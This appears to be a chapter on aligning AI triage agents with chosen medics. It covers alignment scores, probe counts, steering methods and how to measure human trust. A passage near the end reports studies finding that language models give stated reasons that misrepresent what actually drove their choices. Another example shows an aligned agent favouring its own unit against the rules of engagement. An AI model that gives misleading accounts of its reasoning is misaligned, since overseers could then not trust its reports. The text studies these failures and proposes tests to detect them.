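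Cohn and colleagues attribute the failure to the variation that a single number leaves out. Suppose a medic gives the lowest answer, 0, to half the probes and the highest, 1, to the other half, so that her average is 0.5. Suppose also that an agent's score is 1 minus the average distance of its answers from 0.5. An exact copy of the medic would score 0.5, the same as an agent that always gives the lowest answer. An agent that always gives the middle answer, which she never does, would get a perfect score.

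*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) and *ALIGN* still use single numbers. They score an agent by the share of probes on which it picks the option closest to the target. This avoids the bunching, since every probe has a best answer for a given target. On the triage questions in *ALIGN*, unadjusted language models scored almost exactly 50 percent on nearly every attribute, as expected when the targets come in high and low pairs and the model gives the same answer to both. But the method cannot represent someone who wavers. If the options are worth 0 and 1 and the target is 0.7, the closest option is always 1, so an agent modelled on a medic who takes the high option 70 percent of the time would take it every time.

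*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) presented 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In each choice, people had some chance of picking either patient, whereas language models tended to give the same answer every time.

SoarTech therefore replaced the single number with a distribution, which records how often a person gives each kind of answer. To draw a smooth curve from a handful of answers, it used a kernel density estimate. This method places a small bump over each answer and adds the bumps together:

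*f(x)* = (1/*nh*) × Σᵢ *K*((*x* − *xᵢ*)/*h*)

Here *xᵢ* are the *n* answers, *K* is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve, and *h* is the bandwidth, which sets the bump's width. Answers of 0.75, 1, 1 and 0 would give a tall hump near the top of the scale and a small one at the bottom. In SoarTech's internal test, alignment scores based on such curves spread over a wider range and separated agents that the single number had not distinguished.

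The bandwidth, or width of the bell curve placed on each answer, can greatly change the measured difference between a person and an agent even when their answers stay the same. Suppose a person gives one answer of 1 and an agent gives one of 0.75. With a width of 0.05, the two curves barely overlap, and the measure described below puts them more than 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. With a width of 0.25, they overlap heavily and the difference falls to about 0.16.

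### The alignment score, worked through

To compare two distributions, SoarTech used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The idea is to average the two distributions and measure how far each lies from the average. In the form given in PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.js_divergence*, part of a software library for machine learning, the formula is:

*JSD(P, Q)* = ½ *KL(P ‖ M)* + ½ *KL(Q ‖ M)*, where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

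*KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. For *P* and *M* it is the sum of *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) over all types of answer. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It is also the same whichever distribution comes first. The *KL* divergence on its own depends on the order and has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the agent never gives an answer that the person sometimes gives.

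In a simple example with answers grouped as low, middle or high, a medic's proportions are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and an agent's are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Their average is (0.15, 0.4, 0.45).

- Medic to average: 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.15) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.4) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.45) = −0.058 − 0.125 + 0.249 = 0.066
- Agent to average: 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.15) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.45) = 0.083 + 0.161 − 0.175 = 0.068

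Half of each adds up to a divergence of about 0.067 bits.

A good match has a low divergence but should have a high alignment score, so the divergence has to be converted. DARPA asked only for a score that runs "notionally" from 0 to 1 and left the method to bidders. Cohn and colleagues report scores with a maximum of 1 but give no formula for the conversion. The simplest choice, 1 minus the divergence, gives 0.93 here. Another common choice, 1 minus the square root of the divergence, gives 0.74. It is used because the square root behaves like an ordinary distance. Both are reasonable, so a reader cannot interpret a reported 0.74 without knowing which one the team used.

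Even a score of 0.93 is only slightly better than random choice. An agent that picks low, middle and high at random with equal probability diverges from the same medic by 0.076 bits and scores 0.92. Alignment scores therefore need a comparison, such as the score of the same agent with its adjustment switched off.

Pooling the answers also removes the record of which answer went with which probe. Suppose a medic gives the highest answer to three probes about soldiers and the lowest to three about civilians, and an agent does the reverse. Their distributions are identical, so the divergence is 0, although they disagree about every patient. DARPA's call required an aligned agent to show the same attributes as the trusted people "in the same contexts", which cannot be checked from a pooled distribution.

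Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, used a cruder score that avoids this problem. They gave 263 civilians four triage choices and showed each of them a simulated decision-maker's choices in four matching scenarios. Each pair scored 1 if the participant and the decision-maker made the same choice and 0 if they made opposite ones. The scenarios in a pair shared a trade-off but differed in detail so that participants would not recognise the question. In one pair, for example, both scenarios offered the chance to treat a child who would then have a better quality of life, but the child's sex, the injury and its cause differed. This score tracks individual decisions but ignores near misses, and with only four pairs per person it gives only a weak measure of anyone's general tendencies.

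Neither score captures the reasons for a choice. Weller and Barkett (2026) use the term "process misalignment" for cases in which a language model and an organisation may reach the same answers while giving different weight to the facts. To detect it, they estimate from many decisions how heavily each side weighs each fact, then compare the two sets of weights. For example, if the soldier with the better odds belonged to the medic's own unit in every probe, an agent that favours the unit and a medic who favours the odds would always agree. They would disagree when a soldier from outside the unit had the better odds.

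### Too few probes

Early analyses at SoarTech suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, which is a lot to ask of a working medic. Ten scenarios would need 300 to 500 probes, using up DARPA's limit of "no more than hundreds of questions" for a whole domain. The rehearsal used about 12 probes per attribute, which Cohn and colleagues judged too few for a detailed curve. The next study used only six per scenario, on the grounds that the clearer injury cues and a new way of building distributions from few answers would compensate.

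Suppose the medic in the example above, with the profile (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), takes two versions of the test and her tendencies don't change. By chance alone, her two sets of answers will differ by about 0.14 bits on average with six probes in each, 0.07 with 12 and 0.02 with 40. The agent in the example was 0.067 bits away from her, which is about the difference that chance alone produces with 12 probes. The smoothing in a kernel density estimate reduces this noise but also blurs real differences.

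Clearer cues make each answer more informative, so fewer are needed. But six answers can still provide only limited information.

SoarTech's later solution was to use other people's answers. Under the original method, an expert decided in advance that an answer was worth, say, 0.75. Under the new one, a larger group first answers simple trade-off questions and the realistic probes. Their answers show how likely people with a low, middle or high value of an attribute are to make each choice. When a new person or agent answers the same probes, the team looks for the attribute value that best explains all the answers together.

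Bayes' rule, which the agent in the previous section used to interpret the fog report, is one way to do this. Suppose a medic is equally likely to be low, middle or high on value of life. On the first probe she treats the soldier who is likelier to survive, as 20 percent of low scorers, 50 percent of middle scorers and 90 percent of high scorers do. On the second she treats the more critical soldier, as 90, 80 and 70 percent of the three groups do. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.18, 0.40 and 0.63, which rescale to probabilities of 15, 33 and 52 percent. Scoring her two answers as 1 and 0 would have given an average of 0.5. The calibrated estimate leans towards high because most people in all three groups make the same choice on the second probe, so her answer there changes the estimate less.

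Cohn and colleagues report that calibration made the profiles more accurate and better at predicting trust. Nobody knows a medic's true value on an attribute, so the improved prediction is the evidence that the profiles are more accurate. The team found this improvement by rescoring a study whose results for quality of life had been weak, so it needs to be confirmed with new participants. Calibration also ties the scale to the group that supplied the answers, so a medic who looks average among army medics might look extreme among civilian nurses.

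### Whether attributes stay the same

A profile is useful only if the tendency it records carries over to the next decision, and Cohn and colleagues assume that it does. In their example, a medic who strongly prefers to save the most lives starts with the patients who have better odds and turns to the critical ones once enough people are safe. Her behaviour changes, but Cohn and colleagues regard the underlying value as constant.

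That is plausible, but if every change in behaviour can count as the same value expressed differently, no result could prove the assumption wrong. The researchers would have to state beforehand which changes they expect. The SoarTech team set probes in deserts, jungles, cities and submarines, but Cohn and colleagues do not report whether the same person had the same profile in each. In their first study, ten people, some without medical training, gave answers that fell into clusters. Each point in the plot is one answer, not one person, so the clusters show that answers differed in kind but not whether anyone was consistent.

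DARPA has been more cautious, and warned in its 2022 call that attributes may change across scenarios. In an August 2025 SBIR notice inviting small companies to study the question, it still described the link between attributes and decisions as a hypothesis to validate. It also asked for models that allow some people to be more consistent than others.

A simple, direct test would be to give a medic 20 probes set in a desert and 20 equivalent ones set on a submarine, then compare the two profiles. For the medic in the example, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.04 bits. If differences of that size are typical across many medics, the setting probably doesn't matter much. If 0.15 is typical, the agent needs a separate profile for each setting. Repeating the test after a night without sleep would show whether the profile still holds when the medic is tired. McVay and colleagues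 report that people's answers to the later probes predicted some of what they did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, which is some evidence that profiles are stable, at least over a short period.

### What three to five experts can represent

With enough probes, a pool of five can represent those five people well. It can also prove that reasonable experts disagree, because that takes only two trusted medics who choose differently.

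A small pool of experts is a poor sample of the profession. Suppose one expert in five holds a minority view about whom to treat first. A randomly chosen pool of five will miss that view 33 percent of the time, and a pool of three will miss it 51 percent of the time. The pool would need 14 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one expert who holds it. If the pool misses the view, an agent could decide exactly as a respected minority would and still receive a low score.

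The majority view in a small pool of experts can also differ from the majority view in the profession. In the program's first phase, DARPA required agents to match the largest cluster of experts in the pool. If the profession divides 60 to 40 on a question, a random pool of five will have a majority for the less popular view 32 percent of the time, and the agent will match that view.

Using the largest cluster is also a choice about fairness. Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) point out that once an AI system affects several people who disagree, aligning it becomes a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. Matching the largest cluster works like a winner-take-all election. If three medics would treat soldier A and two would treat soldier B, the agent always treats A. It could instead treat A 60 percent of the time, in proportion to the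 medics' choices, but then two soldiers with the same wound might get different care by chance.

These objections are much weaker if the commander picked the five medics because he wants casualties treated their way. The pool is then a standard he has set, like a written protocol, and it doesn't have to be typical of anyone else. He still has to justify choosing those medics, and he can't do so by pointing to a high alignment score.

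## Building an agent that decides as a chosen person would

Suppose the commander's chosen medic scores 0.8 for value of life and 0.2 for affiliation on the probes. She strongly prefers to save as many people as possible and gives little preference to her own unit. A developer has to build an agent that decides according to those two scores. The developer can describe the medic to a language model, have the model score the options and let a formula choose, look up similar past decisions, or have the model add up the benefits of each option. None of these methods retrains a language model, so the same agent could later follow a different medic's profile.

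### Describing the person in the prompt

The simplest method is to tell a language model in its prompt how it should decide. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* tried this on 62 triage scenarios that cognitive scientists wrote for the purpose. Each scenario tests one of six attributes, and its options are labelled "high" or "low" on that attribute. For high continuing care, for example, the prompt tells the model to favour patients already under treatment, even when switching to new ones might help more people.

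The language model Llama 2 13B picked the high option 49.4 percent of the time and the low option 50.6 percent when its prompt included no target. When the prompt included the target, the model matched high targets 79.6 percent of the time and low targets 76.1 percent.

The researchers then added a voting step. They ran the model five times with the target prompt and five times with the opposite prompt, and subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose a model leans towards option A whatever the prompt. With the target prompt it picks A three times and B twice, and with the opposite prompt it picks A four times and B once. A simple majority under the target prompt would choose A. Subtraction leaves A with −1 and B with +1, so the agent chooses B. The voting step raised accuracy to 83.0 percent for high targets and 86.4 percent for low ones. Five votes with the target prompt alone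 did not improve accuracy, so the benefit came from the subtraction.

These figures depend on the labels, which are open to dispute. In one scenario, a medic and an inexperienced assistant face six casualties. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or split them, so that the medic's three have a high chance and the assistant's three a low one. The dataset labels the second option risk-averse. If moderate, high and low mean 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, both options save three people on average, and the number of survivors does vary less under the second (a standard deviation of 0.98 against 1.22). But many cautious medics would think it riskier to leave three people with poor odds. An agent that matches the label may therefore not match what the commander means by caution. Chen and colleagues reported "frequent alignment errors" in the 62 scenarios, which they revised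 and expanded to 200.

Prompting takes seconds and needs no record of past decisions. Its main limit is that words are imprecise. A developer can easily describe a person who takes risks or one who avoids them, but would struggle to describe a risk preference of 0.8 in a way that makes a model treat it differently from 0.6.

### Scoring the options and measuring distance

*Steerable Pluralism* uses a formula instead of the language model to make the choice, in a method called few-shot comparative regression. For each attribute separately, the model receives a definition, five similar scenarios with their scores, and the new scenario. It writes a short reason and a score from 0 to 100 for every option. The formula then picks the option whose scores across all attributes are closest to the target.

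Take the medic's target of (0.8, 0.2), and suppose the model's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are (0.9, 0.6) for option A and (0.5, 0.3) for option B. The distances are:

- Option A: √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.6 − 0.2)²) = √0.17 = 0.41
- Option B: √((0.5 − 0.8)² + (0.3 − 0.2)²) = √0.10 = 0.32

The agent chooses B. Option A matches the medic more closely on saving lives, but it favours her own unit much more than she would.

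This calculation treats a gap on one attribute as exactly as bad as an equal gap on the other. Suppose the medic cares far more about saving lives, so the developer gives value of life a weight of 0.8 and affiliation a weight of 0.2:

- Option A: √(0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16) = √0.040 = 0.20
- Option B: √(0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.01) = √0.074 = 0.27

Now the agent chooses A. The choice flips once the first weight is more than 1.875 times the second. The medic's profile doesn't supply these weights, because her scores on two attributes don't show which she would give up when they conflict. To find them, the developer would need probes that set one attribute against the other. *Steerable Pluralism* weights all attributes equally and leaves unequal weights to future work.

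The distance rule also penalises an option for going past the target. If one option scores 1.0 for value of life and another scores 0.7, an agent with a target of 0.8 picks the second, even though the medic would probably be happy to save the extra people by choosing the first.

*Steerable Pluralism* tested the method on two benchmarks, neither of them about triage. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains moral questions from Reddit with chatbot replies, which crowd workers labelled for six values such as care and loyalty. HelpSteer2 contains pairs of chatbot answers labelled for five qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Every combination of label levels is a possible target, which makes 117,649 targets for the first benchmark and 3,125 for the second. Across all targets, two small models picked the right reply only 55 to 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from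 guessing between two replies.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better on a sample of the targets. With regression, it scored 58.9 percent on the moral questions and 68.4 percent on HelpSteer2, compared with 54.8 and 57.2 percent with prompting. Prompting did worst on complicated targets, and with smaller models it fell to chance on HelpSteer2 when the target included all five qualities. Adding examples of correct choices to the prompt made little difference, so the advantage of regression doesn't seem to come from its examples alone. *Steerable Pluralism* attributes the advantage to having the model score all the options side by side, which was slightly more accurate than scoring each one separately.

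Which method works best also depends on the test. On the triage scenarios, *ALIGN* found that Kaleido, a smaller model that specialises in judging which values an action supports, scored 81 to 83 percent, while four general models with prompts scored 66 to 75 percent. On the two benchmarks in *Steerable Pluralism*, Kaleido was only slightly better than chance.

In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025) applied regression to battlefield triage and reported alignment scores 31 percent higher on average than an unaligned agent's. Their score compares only the agent's average with the target, so it has the same weakness as SoarTech's single number.

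One of their examples shows a more serious problem. A medic must choose between a wounded soldier from his own unit and a wounded enemy, under rules of engagement that require neutral treatment. The unaligned agent cites the rules and treats the enemy. The aligned agent, with a target of 90 out of 100 for favouring one's own group, treats the soldier because he belongs to the medic's unit. The method worked as designed, but the agent chose for a reason that the rules exclude. A distance formula only measures how close a choice is to the target, so developers have to add any rule that overrides the target separately.

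Regression is also slow. On one graphics processor, it took between 64 and 380 seconds per scenario with every attribute in the target, while prompting took 6 to 13 seconds. At the rate of decay used earlier for the two bags of blood, a decision that took 380 seconds would lose about 0.19 of its value. However, the agent can store its scores, so if the commander changes, it can compare them with the new target almost at once. If a third casualty appears, it has to score everything again.

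### Finding similar past decisions

Case-based reasoning works from precedent. Molineaux, Weber and colleagues built the main example for DARPA's program (*Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, 2024). Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues later tested the method outside medicine (*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, 2025).

The agent first builds a library of past decisions. For each one, it stores the situation, the choice, an attribute value and the results of several analyses. The analyses include simulations that play out each option many times with random events, and estimates of facts that nobody observed directly. The agent also learns which features matter most in judging whether two cases are similar.

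When a new case arrives, the agent looks up the most similar past cases for each option. Suppose the three cases most like "treat the soldier with the leg wound" score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on value of life, and the agent weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by similarity. Its estimate for that option is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.79. It does the same for the other options, then chooses the option whose estimate is closest to the target.

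This is easy for the people involved to inspect. A medic who disagrees with the agent can look at the three cases and object that one of those soldiers had no tourniquet. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (Rauch, Addison and colleagues, 2024) describes justifications that also list the factors for and against a decision and the weight of each.

Mainali and colleagues compared this method with prompting and voting on a dataset of health insurance choices, using three invented customers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 0.892 for the case-based agent, 0.892 for GPT-4 and 0.895 for GPT-5. The language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme customers, but their overall scores imply an accuracy of only about 0.7 for the moderate one, for whom the case-based agent was more accurate.

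Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to put into words. The voting step may have made things worse, because for the moderate customer it subtracts the votes of both extreme customers. This penalises the right answer whenever either of them would choose it too.

The comparison was not quite even, because the case-based agent learned from 5,000 labelled probes and the language models saw none. A neural network had also filled in the labels, so the test measures how well each method reproduces a consistent set of labels, which real customers might not follow. No medic will answer 5,000 probes, but the library can include other people's decisions if someone has labelled them with attribute values.

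### Adding up the benefits

Chen and colleagues' DecisionFlow totals the weighted factors for each option and picks the option with the highest total, rather than the one closest to a target. It therefore doesn't penalise an option for saving more lives than the target calls for. It can also rule out options that break a constraint, which would be one way to enforce the rules of engagement. But the target is still described in words such as "high utilitarianism", so intermediate values are as hard to express as in a prompt.

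Each added step can also introduce errors. Three annotators checked 80 of the method's decisions and found that the weighting and filtering step was the least accurate. In one case with a target of high continuing care, the model left out the fact that a patient was already prepared for surgery. In another, it calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 but chose the option with the lower total, an error that could be avoided by using ordinary software to compare them.

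In tests by Chen and colleagues, a strong model seemed to help more in the later steps than in extracting the right facts at the start, though they stress the importance of that first step. Accuracy on triage averaged 68.4 percent when a small model did every step, 76.5 percent when GPT-4o took over the later steps, and 79.3 percent when GPT-4o extracted the facts as well.

| Method | What makes the choice | Data needed | Speed | What a reviewer can inspect |
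|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The language model | A description of each attribute | 6 to 13 seconds in one test | A written reason |
| Comparative regression | A distance formula | Descriptions and a few hundred scored scenarios | 64 to 380 seconds in the same test | A score and a reason for every option on every attribute |
| Case-based reasoning | Similarity to past cases | A library of labelled decisions, 5,000 in the insurance test | Depends on how many simulations each option needs | The past cases and the weight of each factor |
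| DecisionFlow | The highest total | A description of the target and a few worked examples | Several model calls in a row | The table, the weights and the totals |

None of these methods is clearly best for an agent at a forward post. Prompting is the only one shown to be fast enough for a bleeding patient, but regression gives finer control. A developer who has time could score common types of casualty before the mission and save the results.

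### Making the unaligned control

*ALIGN* lets a developer build an unaligned control fairly easily, by removing only the description of the target and keeping the same model, scenario and answer format. It also fixes the random seed and always has the model give its most probable answer, so that differences don't come from chance.

The aligned agent and its control can still differ in small ways besides the target. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, the aligned prompts describe a military setting, while the unaligned prompt mentions only medical triage. The best aligned version also combines ten answers, while the control gives one. With regression, the aligned agent scores the options and feeds the scores into a formula, while the usual control picks an option directly, so a difference in their results could come from the procedure. A stricter control would keep the scores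 and the formula but use another person's target. It would also test whether the agent matches its target medic better than it matches medics in general.

A control without a target can also favor one label. Without a target, GPT-4o matched the high label on 85.5 percent of the 200 triage problems and the low label on 14.5 percent. With DecisionFlow, it reached 90.5 percent for high targets, a gain of 5 points, and 68.0 percent for low targets, a gain of 53.5 points. A team could report almost any average gain between those two figures by changing the mix of targets, so it should report them separately.

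The broadest evidence that steering works comes from McVay and colleagues, of the evaluation team for DARPA's program. They report that aligned agents matched their targets significantly better than unaligned ones on all four attributes tested: merit, affiliation, personal safety, and search or stay. The same was true for artificial targets that combined two attributes and for four-attribute targets taken from real participants. The advantage also appeared with different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

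The result for real participants matters most because real people have a mixture of high, low and middling scores. However, "significantly better" means only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent can beat a badly fitting control and still differ from the medic on many patients. There is therefore strong evidence that developers can move an agent towards a profile, but much weaker evidence that they can match an intermediate profile precisely, given the results for the moderate insurance customer and the modest scores in *Steerable Pluralism*.

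### Predicting which attributes matter

A profile with four attributes will usually contain some that are irrelevant to a given case. Suppose both soldiers in the earlier calculation belong to the medic's unit, so affiliation should not affect the choice. If the model still gives the options affiliation scores of 0.6 and 0.3, perhaps because one soldier is the medic's friend, the distance rule chooses B because of that irrelevant difference. Setting the weight on affiliation to zero makes the distances 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, so the agent chooses A. If the model had given both options the same affiliation score, the attribute would not have affected the choice.

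Kitware has added a step to its regression method that predicts how relevant each attribute is to the scenario. A simple version would have the model rate each attribute's relevance from 0 to 1 before it sees the target, then use the ratings as weights in the distance formula. If the developer also knows how much the medic cares about each attribute, they can multiply that number by the relevance rating. DecisionFlow similarly weights its factors and, in triage, drops any with a weight below 0.3.

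A cutoff like that risks dropping a relevant attribute, which would remove part of the medic's values from the decision. This is worse than keeping an irrelevant one, which adds some noise. A developer can test the model's predictions on people by changing one fact, such as a soldier's unit, and seeing whether the experts in the reference pool change their choices. If they do, the attribute is relevant, even if the model predicted otherwise.

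### Leanings, leaks and misleading reasons

A model's built-in leanings show up as a gap between its accuracy on high and low targets. When the models weren't told the target, the gap on the 200 triage problems was 22 points for a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and 71 points for GPT-4o. Describing the target to GPT-4o and taking its immediate answer still left a gap of 66 points. DecisionFlow reduced it to 22.5 points.

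This is probably because developers train these models to be fair and helpful, while some low targets require the opposite. The prompt for low fairness in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* says that the model's reasoning should "reflect your prejudices". Regression is less affected, apparently because it is easier for a model to score an option as unfair than to choose it. In *Steerable Pluralism*, regression's accuracy was similar for high and low targets.

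An agent given one attribute as a target can also reason from another. In one triage scenario, an ambulance crew with room for only one patient has already loaded a wounded robber when they learn that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. Llama 2, with a target of high continuing care, kept the robber, partly because it reasoned that nobody should judge whether a patient deserves care. That is a position on moral desert, so a tester can't tell from this scenario which attribute the agent followed.

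Some leaks between attributes come from overlapping definitions. The low-fairness prompt tells the model to favour people who were injured "while being virtuous or innocent", which is close to the definition of high moral desert. To find leaks, a tester can change the target for one attribute, hold the others fixed and measure all of them. If raising the target for continuing care also changes the agent's choices on probes that involve only blame, the two attributes are not separate.

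An agent's stated reason can also be misleading. With the voting method, the agent displays a reason chosen at random from the runs that gave the winning answer, so the reader sees the explanation for only one of ten votes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that even the reason given in a single run can mislead. Freedman and Toni gave models from four families choices between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. From each model's earlier choices, they estimated how much weight it gave each attribute. These estimates predicted 80.4 percent of its new choices, but the attribute the model named as most important was the one with the most estimated influence only 61.0 percent of the time.

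Many of the mismatches occurred in close decisions. The stated and estimated reasons differed in 42 percent of cases when the top two attributes had nearly equal influence, but in only 11 percent when one attribute was clearly ahead. Freedman and Toni then removed one attribute at a time from 314 mismatched cases. Removing the attribute with the most estimated influence changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36.0 percent for the attribute the model had named. The stated reasons were somewhat related to the choices, but less closely than the estimated ones.

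The same test would work on a triage agent. If the agent reports that it chose a soldier because he had better odds of survival, a tester can make the odds equal and run it again, then restore the odds and remove any mention of his unit. If only the second change alters the choice, the agent chose by affiliation. Regression makes part of this check unnecessary, because the formula shows which score determined the choice. A language model still writes the sentence explaining that score, so a tester has to check that sentence in the same way.

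## Measuring trust with questionnaires, behaviour and blind choices

An agent that matches a trusted medic's profile is only useful off the loop if somebody will hand decisions over to it. To find out whether the hospital commander would, researchers can ask him, watch what he does, or record his body's reactions. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews 30 such measures and matches them to the steps of the 1995 model of trust. Questionnaires mostly capture how trustworthy a system seems and how willing a person feels to rely on it. Behaviour captures a later step, the risk the person takes. That risk also depends on how dangerous the situation looks, so two good measures can disagree.

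### Questionnaires

The most widely used published trust questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues from 2000. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "The system has integrity". To get a single score, the researcher reverses the distrust ratings and averages all twelve.

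That average treats distrust as the opposite of trust, which may be a mistake. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, analysed the answers of 270 people and found that the trust and distrust items formed two separate groups. A medic who is both impressed by an agent and worried about it might give every statement a 6. Her average would be 4.3, close to the 4 of a colleague with no strong feelings either way. Separate scores for trust and distrust would show the difference between them.

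Scores on the checklist do vary with how well a system works. In the same study, people read a short story about an AI system that had served them well or badly. Trust in a medical diagnosis app averaged 4.66 in the good version and 2.66 in the bad one. People's background, their general tendency to trust and the version they had read together explained 64 percent of the variation in their intention to use the app, and adding the trust score raised this to 88 percent. But the app was fictional, and people stated their intentions just after filling in the checklist. McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version of the checklist for studies that measure trust repeatedly.

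People answer the Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction in percentages. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) adapted 12 of its items, including "What percent of the time was the robot dependable?" and "What percent of the time did this robot follow directions?" This works well when people can count successes and failures. But when no answer is clearly right, a medic asked how often an agent gave the blood to the appropriate soldier can only report how often she agreed with it.

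Scores can also reflect a system's manner. Heron and Lau had people solve puzzles with a small talking robot that was either neutral or encouraging and sympathetic. In the 24 sessions where the robot could understand enough speech, the encouraging version scored 77 out of 100 on the percentage scale and the neutral one 59. People's accuracy on the puzzles was about the same (66 percent with the encouraging robot and 60 percent with the neutral one). However, the encouraging robot also gave helpful guidance more often, in 84 percent of exchanges compared with 68 percent, so the two versions differed in more than manner.

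Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most commonly measure trust with questions they write themselves, often a single one about how much the person trusts the system. A single question is quick and can work well, but results from different home-made questions are hard to compare. Even established scales may measure the wrong thing. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* criticises older questionnaires for measuring how trustworthy a system seems in general, when the practical question is whether someone would follow a particular piece of advice. For triage, an equivalent item might be "I would let this agent decide which of these two soldiers gets the blood."

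### Behaviour

Behavioural measures avoid the problem of what people mean by "trust", but researchers have to infer the attitude from the act.

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes | Available off the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a recommendation | Trust | Heavy workload, or the person already agreed | No |
| Overriding the agent | Distrust | Confidence in one's own skill | No |
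| Checking the agent's work | Distrust | Boredom, or checking costs nothing | Only afterwards |
| Delegating a decision | Trust | No time, or no alternative | Yes |

Acceptance rates can overstate trust, because people also accept recommendations that match what they would have chosen anyway. Suppose a medic accepts 90 of an agent's 100 recommendations but would have made the same choice in 80 of those cases without it. She then followed the agent in only 10 of the 20 cases where they differed. Some researchers therefore have people decide before seeing the recommendation, and count only the cases where the two conflict.

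Researchers can also time decisions, on the theory that people who trust a system deliberate less before following it. Another option is the trust game from economics, in which a player receives some money and can send part of it to a partner. The player knows that the amount sent may triple on the way and that the partner may send some back or keep it all. The amount sent is the measure of trust. The game puts real money at stake, but a medic's willingness to risk five dollars on an agent may reveal little about whether she would let it allocate blood.

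Most of these measures assume that a person is present while the agent works. A person who is off the loop has no recommendation to accept or override, which leaves delegation as the measure. Kohn and colleagues consider delegation a strong sign of trust when the person could have done the task instead, but an exhausted medic with six casualties could not. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing any behavioural measure with a questionnaire, to help separate trust from other causes of the behaviour, such as workload.

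### Gaze, sweat and heart rate

Physiological signals could be used to measure trust continuously without interrupting anyone. Gaze is the most established of these signals. People who trust a system less tend to look at it more often, so researchers count glances at the part of the display that the system controls. Others measure sweat or changes in heart rate, expecting people to be calmer when they work with a partner they trust. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking for suitable tasks but advise against using sweat or heart rate as a main measure, because the results so far are unclear. They consider brain recordings promising but still exploratory.

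Most of these measures work poorly in triage. A medic under fire has a fast pulse whether or not she trusts the agent, and eye tracking can't measure the trust of a commander who is asleep. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose estimating trust during a mission from gaze and from how closely people and robots synchronise their movements. The robot could then do less on its own when trust is too low for the task. They acknowledge that eye tracking requires people to wear sensors, which a team assembled in an emergency may not have.

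### How weakly the measures agree

People who report more trust do not reliably behave more trustingly. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". Questionnaires can also disagree with each other. Heron and Lau's neutral robot scored 59 on the percentage scale but 39 on a second trust scale converted to the same 0 to 100 range.

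One reason is that people compare the agent with themselves. Suppose a surgeon rates her trust in an agent at 70 out of 100 and her confidence in her own triage at 90, so she keeps the decision. A soldier with a week of first-aid training rates his trust at 50 and his confidence at 20, so he delegates. He trusts the agent less than she does but relies on it more. If the agent improves and the surgeon's trust rises above 90, she will delegate too. Trust can therefore affect each person's choice even when it predicts little about who delegates more. Researchers are more likely to see the effect if they also record self-confidence and follow the same people over time.

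The amount of trust a person needs also depends on the task. Webb and Hunt give the example of a robot that has to choose between watching a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian. They would have the robot refer that choice to a person, even if the team is happy to let it search a building alone. A commander's general trust score would not show which decisions the commander would leave to the robot.

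### How trust changes over time

Researchers can track changes in trust during a task by having people report periodically whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. A questionnaire given only at the end misses these changes.

A simple model shows how such changes can add up. Let *T* be trust on a scale from 0 to 100. A good outcome closes a fraction *u* of the gap between *T* and 100, and a bad outcome removes a fraction *d* of *T*:

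- after a good outcome: *T′* = *T* + *u*(100 − *T*)
- after a bad outcome: *T′* = *T* − *dT*

Suppose *u* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.3, so that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Starting from 60, two good outcomes raise trust to 64 and then 67.6. One bad outcome cuts it to 47.3, and it takes five more good ones to get back above 67.6.

In the long run, trust fluctuates around the level where the average gain equals the average loss. If a share *q* of outcomes are good, that level is 100*uq* / (*uq* + *d*(1 − *q*)). For an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the level is 75. If *u* and *d* were equal, the level would be 90, which matches the agent's success rate. Someone who gains trust quickly and loses it slowly (*u* = 0.3, *d* = 0.1) would settle at about 96. People can therefore watch an agent for months, remember everything and still trust it too little or too much.

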